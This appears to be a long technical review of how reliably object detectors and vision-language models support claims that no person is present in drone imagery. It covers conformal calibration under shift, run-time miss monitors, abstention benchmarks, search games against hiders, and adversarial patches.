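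Results were much worse at night. On a larger collection of driving images, a detector with a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Calibrating on night images brought misses back within the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A detector that draws that many false boxes will almost never return an empty picture, so the operator loses the claims of absence that the limit on misses was supposed to support.

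Between 11% and 18% of objects got no matching box even at a threshold of 0.001, so no threshold could bring the miss rate below that. An abstention rule based on box scores cannot flag these objects either, because they have no box to score.

Taylor and colleagues therefore take an approach similar to Chow's and let the user choose λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. The system keeps a box if the probability that it shows a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 10, the cut-off is 9.1%. A separate model estimates these probabilities from the detector's outputs. It was well calibrated on new images from the same collection as its training data, but in fog, 17% of the boxes it scored near that cut-off were real. The shift to fog made the model underconfident, so the system discarded boxes that were worth keeping. The researchers plan to add a conformal limit.

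### Extending the guarantee to new scenes

The simplest way to handle shifting conditions is to calibrate the model separately for each one, but this requires enough labelled images of each condition and a system that can recognise which condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues' camera-based weather estimators could not recognise fog. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of laser-scanner detectors, notes that separate guarantees for subsets of the data become uninformative when a subset is small.

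Another approach gives more weight to the calibration images that resemble the new scenes:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_calibration(x)

If 10% of the calibration images show night but half of the drone's flights will be at night, each night image gets a weight of 5 and each day image a weight of 0.56. A detector that misses 10% of people by day and 33% by night misses an average of 12% on the calibration set. Weighting raises that average to 21.5%, the correct rate for the new flights. The method then picks a lower threshold to compensate.

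Under covariate shift, correct weights restore the guarantee but reduce the effective sample size. By a common rule of thumb, 100 images with these weights are equivalent to only about 36 unweighted ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that large weights may require larger calibration sets. It also assumes an upper limit on the weights, which rules out scenes that the calibration set could never have contained. Reweighting a calibration set that has no pictures of snow cannot make it represent snowy scenes.

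The weights are a further difficulty. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) keeps the guarantee valid while calibration data accumulate, even under shift, but takes the weights as given. A drone over a new village would have to estimate them from unlabelled pictures. Other work bounds how much the guarantee weakens under any shift, using the total variation distance between old and new data, but Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody knows this distance in practice. Combining abstention with conformal limits does not remove the problem. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) combines them and expressly claims no robustness to shift.

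*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines what a system can guarantee when it has to estimate the shift, and concludes that some failures can't be detected by any check that uses only unlabelled data. For example, pictures of the sleepers whom a detector takes for rolled carpets may get ordinary weights, and the calculated miss rate may look fine. Finding the error requires a labelled audit, in which someone on the ground records where people are and compares that with what the detector marked.

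## Can a monitor catch the objects a detector misses?

Abstention cannot flag a person the detector never drew a box around, so some researchers train a second model, called a run-time monitor, to predict the detector's misses. The monitor can work only if there is evidence of the miss, either inside the detector or in other data.

### Where detectors lose objects

Miller and colleagues followed each missed object through Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet to find the component that lost it. They distinguish five mechanisms, with these shares of the misses on COCO's everyday photographs:

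| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | No candidate box fits the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Regressor | Adjusting the edges moves a well-placed box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Background | The classifier scores every well-placed box as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Wrong class | The classifier gives a well-placed box to another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
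| Calibration | A badly placed box with a higher score deletes the good one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The shares were quite different on images from robots. When a humanoid robot looked at books, bottles and cups that a person was turning in front of it, wrong class labels accounted for about 56% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 64% of RetinaNet's. On images from robots exploring underground, background errors made up 83% and 95% of the two detectors' misses, respectively. An operator would notice a wrong label more easily than a background error, because the picture still has a box on it.

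Miller and colleagues suggest using Faster R-CNN's filtering stage as a warning. That stage had picked out the objects that the classifier then scored as background, so a region it rates highly that gets no final box should be checked again. This method would not work for RetinaNet, which has no such stage.

### Looking for traces of a miss

In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) looked for missed cars by comparing detections across neighbouring images. Their system tracks each detected car from frame to frame and flags a candidate miss when the detector finds nothing where the tracker expects a car. It also calculates where cars detected by one camera of a stereo pair should appear in the other camera's image, and checks whether the detector found them there. Many candidates are wrong because trackers drift and cars pass behind things, so a classifier separates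 the real misses from the false ones using simple clues, such as a candidate's size and its overlap with other boxes.

They trained the system on scenes from a computer game and tested it on KITTI, a standard set of real driving images. They scored the classifier by average precision, which measures how well it ranks real misses above false ones, with 1 being perfect. With the best of three detectors, it scored 0.94 for tracking and 0.88 for stereo. The two methods mostly caught different misses. Tracking flagged 1,335 and stereo 1,509, but only 493 were flagged by both.

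Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that a car the detector never finds, in any frame from either camera, produces no candidate. The method can therefore catch brief misses but not persistent ones. The 0.94 figure covers only candidates, so it excludes the persistent misses.

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, looked inside the detector instead. When their traffic-sign detector missed a sign, its feature maps, the grids of numbers that its filters produce, usually still showed strong activity at that spot. Their alarm uses this in four steps:

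1. Mark the regions of one feature map where activity is high.
2. Ignore regions where the detector has already drawn a box.
3. For each remaining region, record the strongest activity in every channel of 33 feature maps, which gives 4,640 numbers.
4. Pass these numbers to a classifier trained on earlier misses, which decides whether the region contains a missed sign.

On Belgian road images, the detector missed 25% of signs in normal weather, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. At a setting that caught 80% of the misses, again counting only those that left an active region, 90% of the alarms were correct in normal weather, 89% in rain and 77% in fog. The alarm did just as well on German roads in normal weather, without retraining.

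Other monitors compare data from different sensors. If a laser scanner detects something solid where the camera's detector marks nothing, one of the two may be wrong. Unlike a monitor that uses only the camera's data, this comparison could catch a person the camera never recorded. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, note that fitting extra sensors just for monitoring is not always worth the cost. Two sensors can also miss the same object, for example when an awning blocks both the laser and the camera.

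### Judging a whole frame

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, describe a monitor that judges each frame as a whole. To label a frame, they match the detector's boxes to the annotated boxes. Two boxes match if they have the same class and the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together. The frame is faulty if any annotated object has no match, even if the detector missed only one cyclist among thirty vehicles. Some earlier monitors predicted an average accuracy score for each frame, which can hide a single miss.

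The monitor takes as input the output of four stages of the detector's network, which range from fine detail to larger patterns. It averages each stage's output over the image to get a list of 256 to 2,048 numbers, then converts the four lists to a common length. An attention mechanism learns how much weight to give each stage and combines the lists into one prediction, either "faulty" or "sound".

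Keser and Knoll used two detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR, and two datasets. KITTI has 7,481 labelled images, while BDD100K has 100,000 with more varied weather and light. They trained each detector on one part of a dataset, froze it, and ran it on a second part to collect the objects it missed. They then trained the monitor on those misses and tested it on a third part.

| Data | Detector | AUROC | Faulty frames passed as sound |
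|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | DETR | 0.91 | 21% |
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 20% |
| BDD100K | DETR | 0.80 | 13% |
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 0.72 | 3% |

The monitor had a higher AUROC than three earlier monitors in all four cases. But in this table, the lower its AUROC, the fewer faulty frames it passed.

The 3% is less impressive than it looks, because a monitor that flags every frame passes no faulty ones. Keser and Knoll do not report how many sound frames their monitor flagged, but to pass only 3% of faulty frames with an AUROC of 0.72, it must have flagged at least 26% of sound ones, and probably more than half.

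### Why a higher AUROC can let more through

On KITTI with DETR, an older monitor that reads only the last stage had a slightly lower AUROC than Keser and Knoll's monitor (0.89 against 0.91). But it failed to flag 6% of faulty frames, compared with 21% for theirs.

The difference comes from the threshold, which AUROC ignores. Suppose two monitors flag every frame that scores above 0.5. The first gives four faulty frames scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.45 and 0.4, and four sound frames 0.3 or less. Every faulty frame outranks every sound one, so its AUROC is 1, but it misses two of the four faulty frames. The second gives the faulty frames 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the sound ones 0.65, 0.55, 0.2 and 0.1. One sound frame outranks a faulty one, so its AUROC is 0.94. It flags all four faulty frames but also raises two false alarms. With a threshold of 0.35, the first monitor would make no errors, but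 someone has to choose the threshold before the frames arrive.

Keser and Knoll attribute the reversal to DETR's accuracy, which they say left few faulty frames and an imbalanced set of labels. But their results suggest that faulty frames were the majority. If their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, refers to faulty frames, the older monitor's results are possible only if DETR missed something in more than half of the test frames.

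Yatbaz and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a monitor for laser-scanner data. Adding the three previous frames to its input raised its AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. At a threshold of 0.5, however, it caught 66% of faulty frames, down from 74%, and gave false alarms on 37% of sound frames, down from 47%.

To catch 95% of faulty frames, the same monitor had to flag 76% of the fault-free ones. About 15% of the test frames were faulty, so it would give about 790 warnings per 1,000 test frames, and more than four in five would be false. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend it only as a lightweight extra signal alongside other evidence.

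### Errors in conditions nobody has recorded

These monitors try to predict errors rather than recognise unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the right goal, partly because nobody can say exactly where "unfamiliar" begins. When they brightened a set of photographs, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, but it is unclear whether those pictures should count as out-of-distribution. It is usually much clearer whether the classifier got a picture right.

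Their other reason is that models also make mistakes on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues used the true labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector. In their tests with new classes, it typically let through more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It did worse on known classes with a changed appearance, where it also rejected many images that the classifier had got right.

This argument about how to judge monitors holds whatever data they train on. Guérin and colleagues did not train their own monitors on examples of errors, but Keser and Knoll did train theirs on such examples. This creates a further difficulty, because there are no examples of errors from conditions that nobody has recorded.

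In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) test a monitor that warns when a detector may have missed people. It converts the detector's internal features and those of DINO, a forerunner of the DINOv3 vision model, into short vectors and warns if the angle between them is too wide. The detector found 64.3% of the people in COCO photographs. When the monitor's threshold was set with the aim of rejecting 5% of the images it should accept, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted.

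The same threshold did much less on six collections of unfamiliar images, including sketches, tattoos and bad weather. There the share of people found rose only from 29.1% to 34.2% on average. In bad weather, which is closest to the drone's situation, it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. (The paper's conclusion gives 85% for new visual domains as well, but its results table contradicts this.)

Thresholds have the same weakness. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), Dang, Delmas and colleagues, including Guérin, tested 24 monitors of image classifiers against nine threats, such as new classes, blur and deliberate attacks. Thresholds worked best when the researchers chose them using examples of the threat the monitor would face. Adding examples of the other eight threats did not work as well. When the threat is unknown, the researchers recommend choosing thresholds using familiar data alone.

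The two kinds of monitor can work together. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), again including Guérin, combined three monitors for a system that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. The first checks the aircraft's position and angle against the limits the system was designed for. The second flags images with unusual brightness, colour saturation or detail. The third compares the detector's internal features with those of earlier correct detections.

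The detector made an error on 20% of ordinary test images. Together the monitors caught about half of these errors, but they also rejected images that the detector had got right, which made up 31% of the test set. Under the heaviest simulated noise, the detector failed on 82% of images, and the third monitor caught only about 6% of these failures. That monitor examines the features of boxes the detector has drawn, so it may have had nothing to examine in many of these images. The second monitor caught every failure because it rejected every image. It also rejected almost every image under the lightest noise, when the detector was still right 68% of the time. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many correctly handled images for safety-critical use.

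### What a silent monitor is worth

A monitor trained on labelled misses also learns the annotators' oversights. If the annotators and the detector both missed a cyclist, the frame counts as having no misses, and the monitor learns to accept similar frames. Keser and Knoll suggest that their monitor can reveal gaps in the labels. They show two frames where its alarm counted as false although the annotators had left out distant vehicles in one and a bicycle in the other, but two frames are weak evidence.

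Labelling whole frames also makes busy scenes more likely to be marked as containing a miss, because every extra object is another chance of one. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is why the detector's highest confidence score did worse than chance as a monitor on their data. Frames with a miss tended to contain more objects and therefore to have higher top scores. A monitor could do well on such a test partly by recognising crowded streets, which would not help it catch a miss in a nearly empty courtyard.

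A frame-level warning does not show where the missed object is. This is a serious limit for a car that has to steer around the object, but a less serious one for a claim that nothing is there, because the operator can stop treating the picture as empty.

In the earlier example of 1,000 courtyards, 30 of the 695 unmarked pictures came from occupied ones. Suppose a monitor warns about 80% of these misses and 20% of the unoccupied courtyards, in line with the better results above. Of the pictures with neither a mark nor a warning, 6 show occupied courtyards and 532 show unoccupied ones. The chance that someone is in the courtyard is then about 1% for these pictures, compared with about 4% for all unmarked pictures.

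If awnings and trees hide 40% of the ground, the detector misses 138 people, 120 of whom were hidden from the camera. Pictures of the courtyards where those 120 people are hidden look just like pictures of empty courtyards, so the monitor flags 20% of each. When the monitor gives no warning, the chance that someone is in the courtyard therefore falls only from 17% to 16%.

The monitor's 80% figure, like the detection probability, needs testing on site. Keser and Knoll trained and tested their monitor within each dataset, KITTI and BDD100K, and did not test whether it transfers from one to the other. The most heavily weighted stage also differed between the two, so a monitor tuned on one may not suit the other.

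Keser and Knoll write that the EU AI Act and ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, explicitly call for run-time monitoring in safety-critical systems. They don't mention any catch rate or false-alarm rate that either document requires. In conventional software, according to *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), such monitoring uses fixed rules to detect hardware errors and crashes, and predicting a model's misses is a different kind of problem. A component that only detects glare or fog, like Tesla's, could also count as run-time monitoring, even though it never estimates whether the detector has missed anyone.

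## Do vision-language models say when an image cannot settle a question?

A run-time monitor can warn that something may be wrong with a picture. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, could also describe what is wrong. Given the picture of the courtyard, it could output that no one is visible but that the awning hides enough ground for a person to lie on. Detectors, even those that search by name, cannot report this because they return only boxes or outlines.

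The right reply depends on the question. If an awning hides a child in a courtyard, a model asked "Is anyone visible in this picture?" should answer no, but if asked "Is anyone in the courtyard?" it should say that it cannot tell, because the picture does not show what is under the awning. An operator who wants to know whether the courtyard is empty can easily misread the "no" as meaning that it is.

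*VB* (Tripathi, 2026) tests whether models can judge what is visible in a photograph. It uses 100 scenes, each photographed twice with one small change, such as a moved obstacle. The model must judge a claim true or false, or abstain, and name what limits the view, such as an obstacle, the edge of the frame, or poor light and distance. These limits have different remedies, such as moving the camera or going closer. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best overall score of 0.73 out of 1. But all 300 scored questions have a definite answer, so the scores do not show whether models abstain when they should.

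### Questions that a photograph cannot answer

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, used unedited photographs to test whether models say when an image cannot settle a question. Half of the 1,852 questions in their benchmark, VAD-R, ask for something the photograph does not show well enough. In 52% of these, the relevant detail is too small, and in 44% it is hidden or otherwise not visible. Some questions have more than one problem.

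He and Chen built the benchmark in three steps:

1. A model wrote questions about the photographs, of which about 30,000 passed a first filter.
2. A small classifier guessed from the wording alone whether each question was answerable. He and Chen kept the questions it found hardest, so that the wording would not give the answer away.
3. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, checked 4,066 supposedly unanswerable questions against the photographs and passed 926. He and Chen added as many answerable ones.

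A human expert then checked 100 of the test questions and confirmed the labels of 93.

He and Chen ran 11 models on 300 questions in two ways. In the first, the model received only the photograph and the question. In the second, it had to say whether a viewer could reliably answer from the image. These are the results for four of the newer models:

| Model | Unanswerable questions rejected, no hint | Unanswerable questions rejected, when asked | Answerable questions rejected, when asked |
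|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22% | 86% | 7% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 23% | 97% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12% | 89% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 99% | 62% |

Without a hint, the models answered most of the questions that the photograph could not settle. They did worst on unanswerable counting questions, such as "How many people are in the courtyard?", where no model abstained more than 13% of the time.

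The rates with a hint probably make the models look somewhat better than they are. The third step kept only questions that Qwen3.6-27B had judged unanswerable when asked, and the same model later rejected 97% of them in the test. This step may have removed questions where the gap in the evidence was less obvious.

The closed models in this test are the smaller ones in their makers' ranges. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, found the same pattern in larger models. They made 1,404 pairs of simulated physics questions. One question in each pair is answerable from its video. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question itself makes no sense. Their score is:

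score = accuracy × max(0, abstention on unanswerable items − abstention on answerable items)

A model scores zero if it always abstains or never abstains. When the prompt didn't mention abstention, GPT-5 Pro abstained on 18% of the unanswerable items and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 30%. When told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, they abstained on 64% and 83%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's needless abstentions rose only from 1.5% to 4.2% and its accuracy stayed at 72%, so its score rose from 0.20 to 0.56.

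The hint did much less harm in this test than in VAD-R, perhaps because a wall across a simulated scene is easier to notice than a detail that is slightly too small to make out. When models answered anyway, they usually made up evidence. In samples from six models, 87% to 99% of the unsupported answers described things the video did not show.

Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so these rates may not hold for them.

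### Why a hint inflates the results

A prompt that mentions abstention may help a model use signs of missing evidence that it would otherwise ignore. It also makes the model more likely to abstain on every question, including answerable ones. A test with only unanswerable questions cannot separate the two effects.

*VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind, with 1,500 questions about 300 pictures of impossible or fictional things. One question is what a mechanical horse consumes. The prompt gave models a code for abstaining and examples of uncertain answers. A small model, LLaVA 7B, abstained on 95% to 98% of the questions, but also on 97% of 1,000 ordinary questions that had answers. When the prompt listed four possible answers, all wrong, the model abstained on at most 4%. Nobody could answer the questions about impossible or fictional things, so they reveal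 little about whether a model notices that its view is blocked.

Two other tests include answerable questions. For UNK-VQA, researchers altered ordinary questions and pictures, for instance by masking an object or changing a noun. MM-UPD pairs each solvable multiple-choice question with a broken version. In the broken version, the right option may be missing, the options may not fit the question, or the question may not fit the picture. A model gets credit only if it answers the solvable version and rejects the broken one, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

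MM-UPD has a different weakness. He and Chen trained a classifier on the text alone, and it recognised broken questions with 99.8% accuracy when the right option was missing and 98.1% when the options did not fit. So a model could do well on these questions without examining the picture. On UNK-VQA, the same kind of classifier scored 54%, no better than calling every question unanswerable.

Results with a hint are relevant because an operator can add the hint to every prompt, but they are informative only alongside the rate of needless refusals. With Claude Haiku 4.5, an analyst would have to check 62% of the pictures that were good enough to settle the question.

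### Turning an internal signal into an answer

He and Chen also examined the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes an image and a question. They averaged the states for answerable questions and for unanswerable ones, and used the direction from one average to the other as an axis. A new question gets the score:

z = (h − c) · d / σ

Here h is its hidden state, c is the midpoint between the two averages, d is the direction and σ is the typical spread. A positive score means "answerable". For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this score separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90, even when the prompt did not mention answerability, but without a hint the model abstained on only 13% of the unanswerable test questions.

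A classifier trained on labelled examples can find information that a model never uses, so the AUROC alone does not show that the signal affects the answer. Pramono and colleagues have stronger evidence, because by pushing the hidden states of one layer along a similar direction, they could make models abstain or stop them from abstaining. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes the same gap in models that reason in text, which may recognise that a question lacks information and then answer it anyway. He and Chen suspect that standard training causes this gap by rewarding answers far more than abstentions.

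Rep2Act, a proposed remedy, trains a model to first write a one-letter code for "answerable" or "unanswerable", then keep the rest of its reply consistent with that code. After this training, the small Qwen model rejected 86% of the unanswerable questions in VAD-R, but it also rejected 13% of the answerable ones, up from none. The improvement hardly carried over to other tests. On UNK-VQA, 55% of the model's decisions to answer or abstain were right, compared with 51% before training. Always abstaining would have scored 54%.

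Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, change a model's internal activity without retraining it. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found features that were more active when the model correctly chose "unanswerable" and others that were more active when it answered correctly. While the model processes the prompt, their method strengthens the first group and weakens the second. This is called feature steering. On UNK-VQA, it had these effects on an older model, LLaVA 1.6 with 7 billion parameters:

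| Method | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Instruction to abstain if evidence is lacking | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Rejecting answers that the model rates as probably wrong | 30.4% | 48.5% |
| Feature steering | 31.5% | 50.3% |

Per hundred questions of each kind, steering added 17 correct abstentions and removed 6 correct answers. On balance, it did far better than the instruction, which caused mass refusal, but only one or two questions better than rejecting answers with low self-ratings.

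On MM-UPD, steering raised the share of pairs the model got fully right from 25% to 30% when the right option was missing, from 37% to 46% when the options did not fit, and from 53% to 58% when the question did not fit the picture. The plain instruction did better in the first two cases, with 38% and 51%. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single internal signal controls abstention. If so, a method tuned on questions that do not fit the picture may not help when an awning blocks the view.

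### Errors about what is absent

Models also describe objects that are missing from clear images, an error called object hallucination. Researchers first identified it in captioning systems and later used a benchmark called POPE to test whether models could tell if particular objects were present. According to *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), even leading models wrongly answered yes at a substantial rate.

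For an operator who needs to know that a place is empty, omitting an object that is there is a worse error than inventing one. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) traces omission partly to poor recognition of fine detail. In other cases the model has captured an object's features but has too little confidence in them to mention the object, much as SAM 3 suppressed camouflaged animals that another part of the model had located. Models invent objects, by contrast, because they have learned which things usually appear together.

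Suppressing invented objects can increase omissions. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via False Discovery Controlled Visual Data Splitting* (2026) acknowledges that its method may reject real objects. Its examples of failure include small and partly hidden objects, which is how people often appear in drone pictures.

Expectations can also override a clear picture. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed an expected part from each of 118 photographs and asked ten models whether it was visible. The models were correct on 93% to 98% of the original photographs. On the edited ones, accuracy ranged from 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Telling the models that a detector had not found the part usually helped a little, but only one result exceeded 80%. In all of these errors, the model said that a missing part was visible.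 If expectations cause the errors, a model might also overlook a person where people are rare, such as in a ruin, but the study did not test this.

A model may also leave something out because nobody asked about it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models that omit otherwise reportable safety critical signals*, added a yellow star to chest images. GPT-4o never mentioned the star when asked to count pairs of ribs, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything. The experiment used only 12 base images, but a text version with 64 radiology cases gave similar results. When a model counts the vehicles in a courtyard and mentions no people, its answer is therefore not a report that nobody is there. In a further test with 24 cases, a second model with an open-ended prompt reported every omitted finding.

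Vision-language models have also had trouble with negation. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 79,000 examples, including searches for images that contain some objects but not others. The models often did no better than chance, so a search for courtyards without people could have returned courtyards full of people. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that 20 models did much worse on questions containing a negation than on the original versions. As model size increased, performance first fell and then rose. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, and the improvement among the largest models is a reason to expect better results from newer ones.

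### AbsenceBench

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave language models a text and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71 on a scale where 100 means listing every missing line and nothing else. When Fu and colleagues instead added lines that did not belong in the poems, the three models they tested found almost all of the added lines.

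Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these networks combine information from different parts of a text. Each position has a key k, a list of numbers that describes what it offers, and a query q, which describes what it needs. The weight that a position gives to position j is:

weight on j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q · k_i / √d)

Here d is the length of the lists. The weights over existing positions add up to 1. A deleted line has no position and no key, so it can't receive any weight.

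To test this, Fu and colleagues put the marker "missing line" wherever they had removed a line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 67 to 83, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 36 to 52. These gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because a marker also makes the task easier in other ways. A short program can also work around the weakness by comparing the two texts line by line. *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, Wizwand's page of benchmark results, lists a May 2026 entry for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pipeline that ends in code. The pipeline scored 99 on poems and 100 on numbers, but only 45 on changes to code.

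The explanation does not carry over directly to photographs. A missing line leaves the network nothing to attend to, but a courtyard without people still has paving, and the network can attend to every patch of it. It can also attend to the awning, but not to the ground hidden beneath it.

The markers may be the more useful idea. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that check clinical notes for omissions, argues that a checker cannot add markers, because it would first have to find the gaps, which is the task itself. This is less of a problem for a drone, because a map of its sensor coverage already shows which ground the camera could not see. Software could mark that ground on the image before the vision-language model receives it, but none of these studies tried this.

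### "I cannot tell" and a wrong "no one is there"

A picture that cannot settle a question often contains a sign of the problem, such as an awning, a blur or the edge of the frame. VAD-R tests whether a model responds to such signs. Recognising that "no one is there" is wrong takes a different ability. The man by the tree is in plain view, so the picture does settle whether anyone is visible. If the model overlooks him, nothing in the picture suggests that evidence is missing, and the model may answer "no" with full confidence.

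Abstention tests do not measure this ability and can penalise it. If the model picked up some trace of the man and replied that it could not tell, VAD-R would score that reply as a needless refusal, even though it would help the operator much more than "no". A model could also reject every unanswerable question in the benchmark and still miss people in plain view.

A better test of this ability is whether a model is less confident when its "no" is wrong. Tripathi ran a similar test, ranking each model's answers by stated confidence. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy, but one model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the other's. This measure combines wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers, and the photographs show dormitories and streets at eye level.

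For the courtyard, researchers would have to show a model aerial pictures with people in them and record how often, and how confidently, it says no one is there. None of these studies did so. Without those results, an operator has no detection probability to put into the absence formula, however well the model explains its answer.

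## What changes when someone is hiding from the system?

The detection probabilities used so far are averages over people whose position had nothing to do with the detector. They can be badly wrong for anyone who chose their position because the detector fails there.

Suppose there are 20 equally common settings for a person in a courtyard, such as open paving at noon or deep shade at dusk. A detector finds everyone in 19 of them and nobody in the other. It misses 5% of people who aren't trying to hide, but it misses everyone who knows the weak setting and uses it. Assume a 30% prior chance that someone is there and no false alarms. An empty output lowers that chance to about 2% if the person wouldn't be hiding. If the person would be using the weak setting, the chance stays at 30%, and the operator has learned nothing from the flight.

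If only one person in ten knows the weak setting, the detector misses 14.5% of people overall, and an empty output leaves about a 6% chance that someone is there. More than two thirds of the people it misses are hiding from it. An empty output is no help to an operator looking for those people in particular. It slightly raises the chance that one of them is there, from 3% to 4%, because it rules out most of the others. A test that spread people evenly over the 20 settings would give a recall of 95% in all of these cases.

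### Why the worst place counts

Mathematicians study this problem as a search game. In the version that Lidbetter (2025) reviews in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, a hider picks one of n boxes and a searcher opens boxes one at a time. Opening box j takes time t_j and finds a hider who is there with probability q_j. The searcher wants to finish quickly and the hider wants the search to last. The best average time that the searcher can guarantee is:

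V = min over search plans of [max over boxes j of (expected time to find a hider in box j)]

The "max" appears because the hider will pick whichever box the plan handles worst. The plan's average performance over the boxes does not enter the formula.

A natural strategy for the hider is to choose each box with a probability proportional to t_j/q_j, the time a search takes divided by its chance of success. This favours boxes that are slow to search or where searches often fail. Lidbetter works through a case with two boxes that take equally long to open, where a search succeeds half the time in one and 15 times out of 16 in the other. The strategy puts the hider in the harder box 65% of the time. The searcher's best replies take an average of 2.5 to 3.1 looks to find someone in the harder box and only 1.3 to 2.3 in the easier one, so the hider does better by using the harder box even more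 often. The hider shouldn't use it every time, because the searcher would then look only there. The searcher also has to open every box sometimes, because a hider would never be found in a box that is never opened.

Unlike the searcher in this game, an operator with one picture and a fixed detector cannot go back to the hard places, so an informed hider takes the place with the lowest detection probability. The absence formula should then use that probability as Pd.

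An operator who can choose where to look can partly counter someone who hides where detection is weak. *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (2023) analyses inspections in which each location has its own detection rate. In the simplest case, a drone can photograph one of two courtyards, and its detector finds 90% of people in the first and 30% in the second. If the drone chooses by coin toss, someone in the second has a 15% chance of being found. If it flies to the second three times out of four, the chance is 22.5% in both, so the hider gains nothing by choosing between them. The drone should therefore go more often to the courtyard where its detector is worse, and choose at random so that nobody can predict the flight.

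These results hold only if every detection probability is above zero. The ground under the awning has a detection probability of zero, so the expected search time is infinite. The box-searching games also assume that each look is independent, which is false when misses persist from one look to the next.

The worst case can also be too pessimistic. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) states the usual assumption that both players know the search times and detection probabilities. Few people know these values for a military detector, but many know that a camera cannot see through a roof, which may be all they need to know in a courtyard.

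### Altered appearance, in the laboratory and outside it

Someone hiding can also use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that can make a detector miss the person or vehicle bearing it. Researchers have shown this effect repeatedly. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 94 of these patches and tested them against 11 detectors. When the patches were added to photographs of people, average precision (100% means everyone was found with no false alarms) was 31% overall, ranging from 5% for the most vulnerable detector to 65% for the most resistant.

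This was a deliberate worst case, because the patterns' designers had full access to the detectors. The effect is weaker and much less regular in real scenes. When Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patterns and photographed them, average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to nine metres.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, attached printed patterns to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 pictures of each from different positions. The patterns fooled an image classifier in 45% of the pictures. The success rate ranged from 0.2% to 67% depending on distance and angle, and was 20% to 25% beyond three metres. In laboratory tests, researchers often paste the pattern digitally onto a picture instead. For close views from a steep angle, this method predicted a 60% success rate, but the printed patterns almost never worked. Many published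 success rates may therefore be too high, although this experiment used signs and household objects, and rates for people could differ.

None of these tests resembles the view from a drone at 100 metres. At that distance a printed pattern might cover too few pixels to have any effect, but the person wearing it would also cover few pixels and be hard to detect anyway. There is some evidence from aerial detection of vehicles. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a physical test in which a pattern reduced an undefended model's confidence in the vehicle to 0.01, while a model trained with the paper's defence kept a confidence of 0.75.

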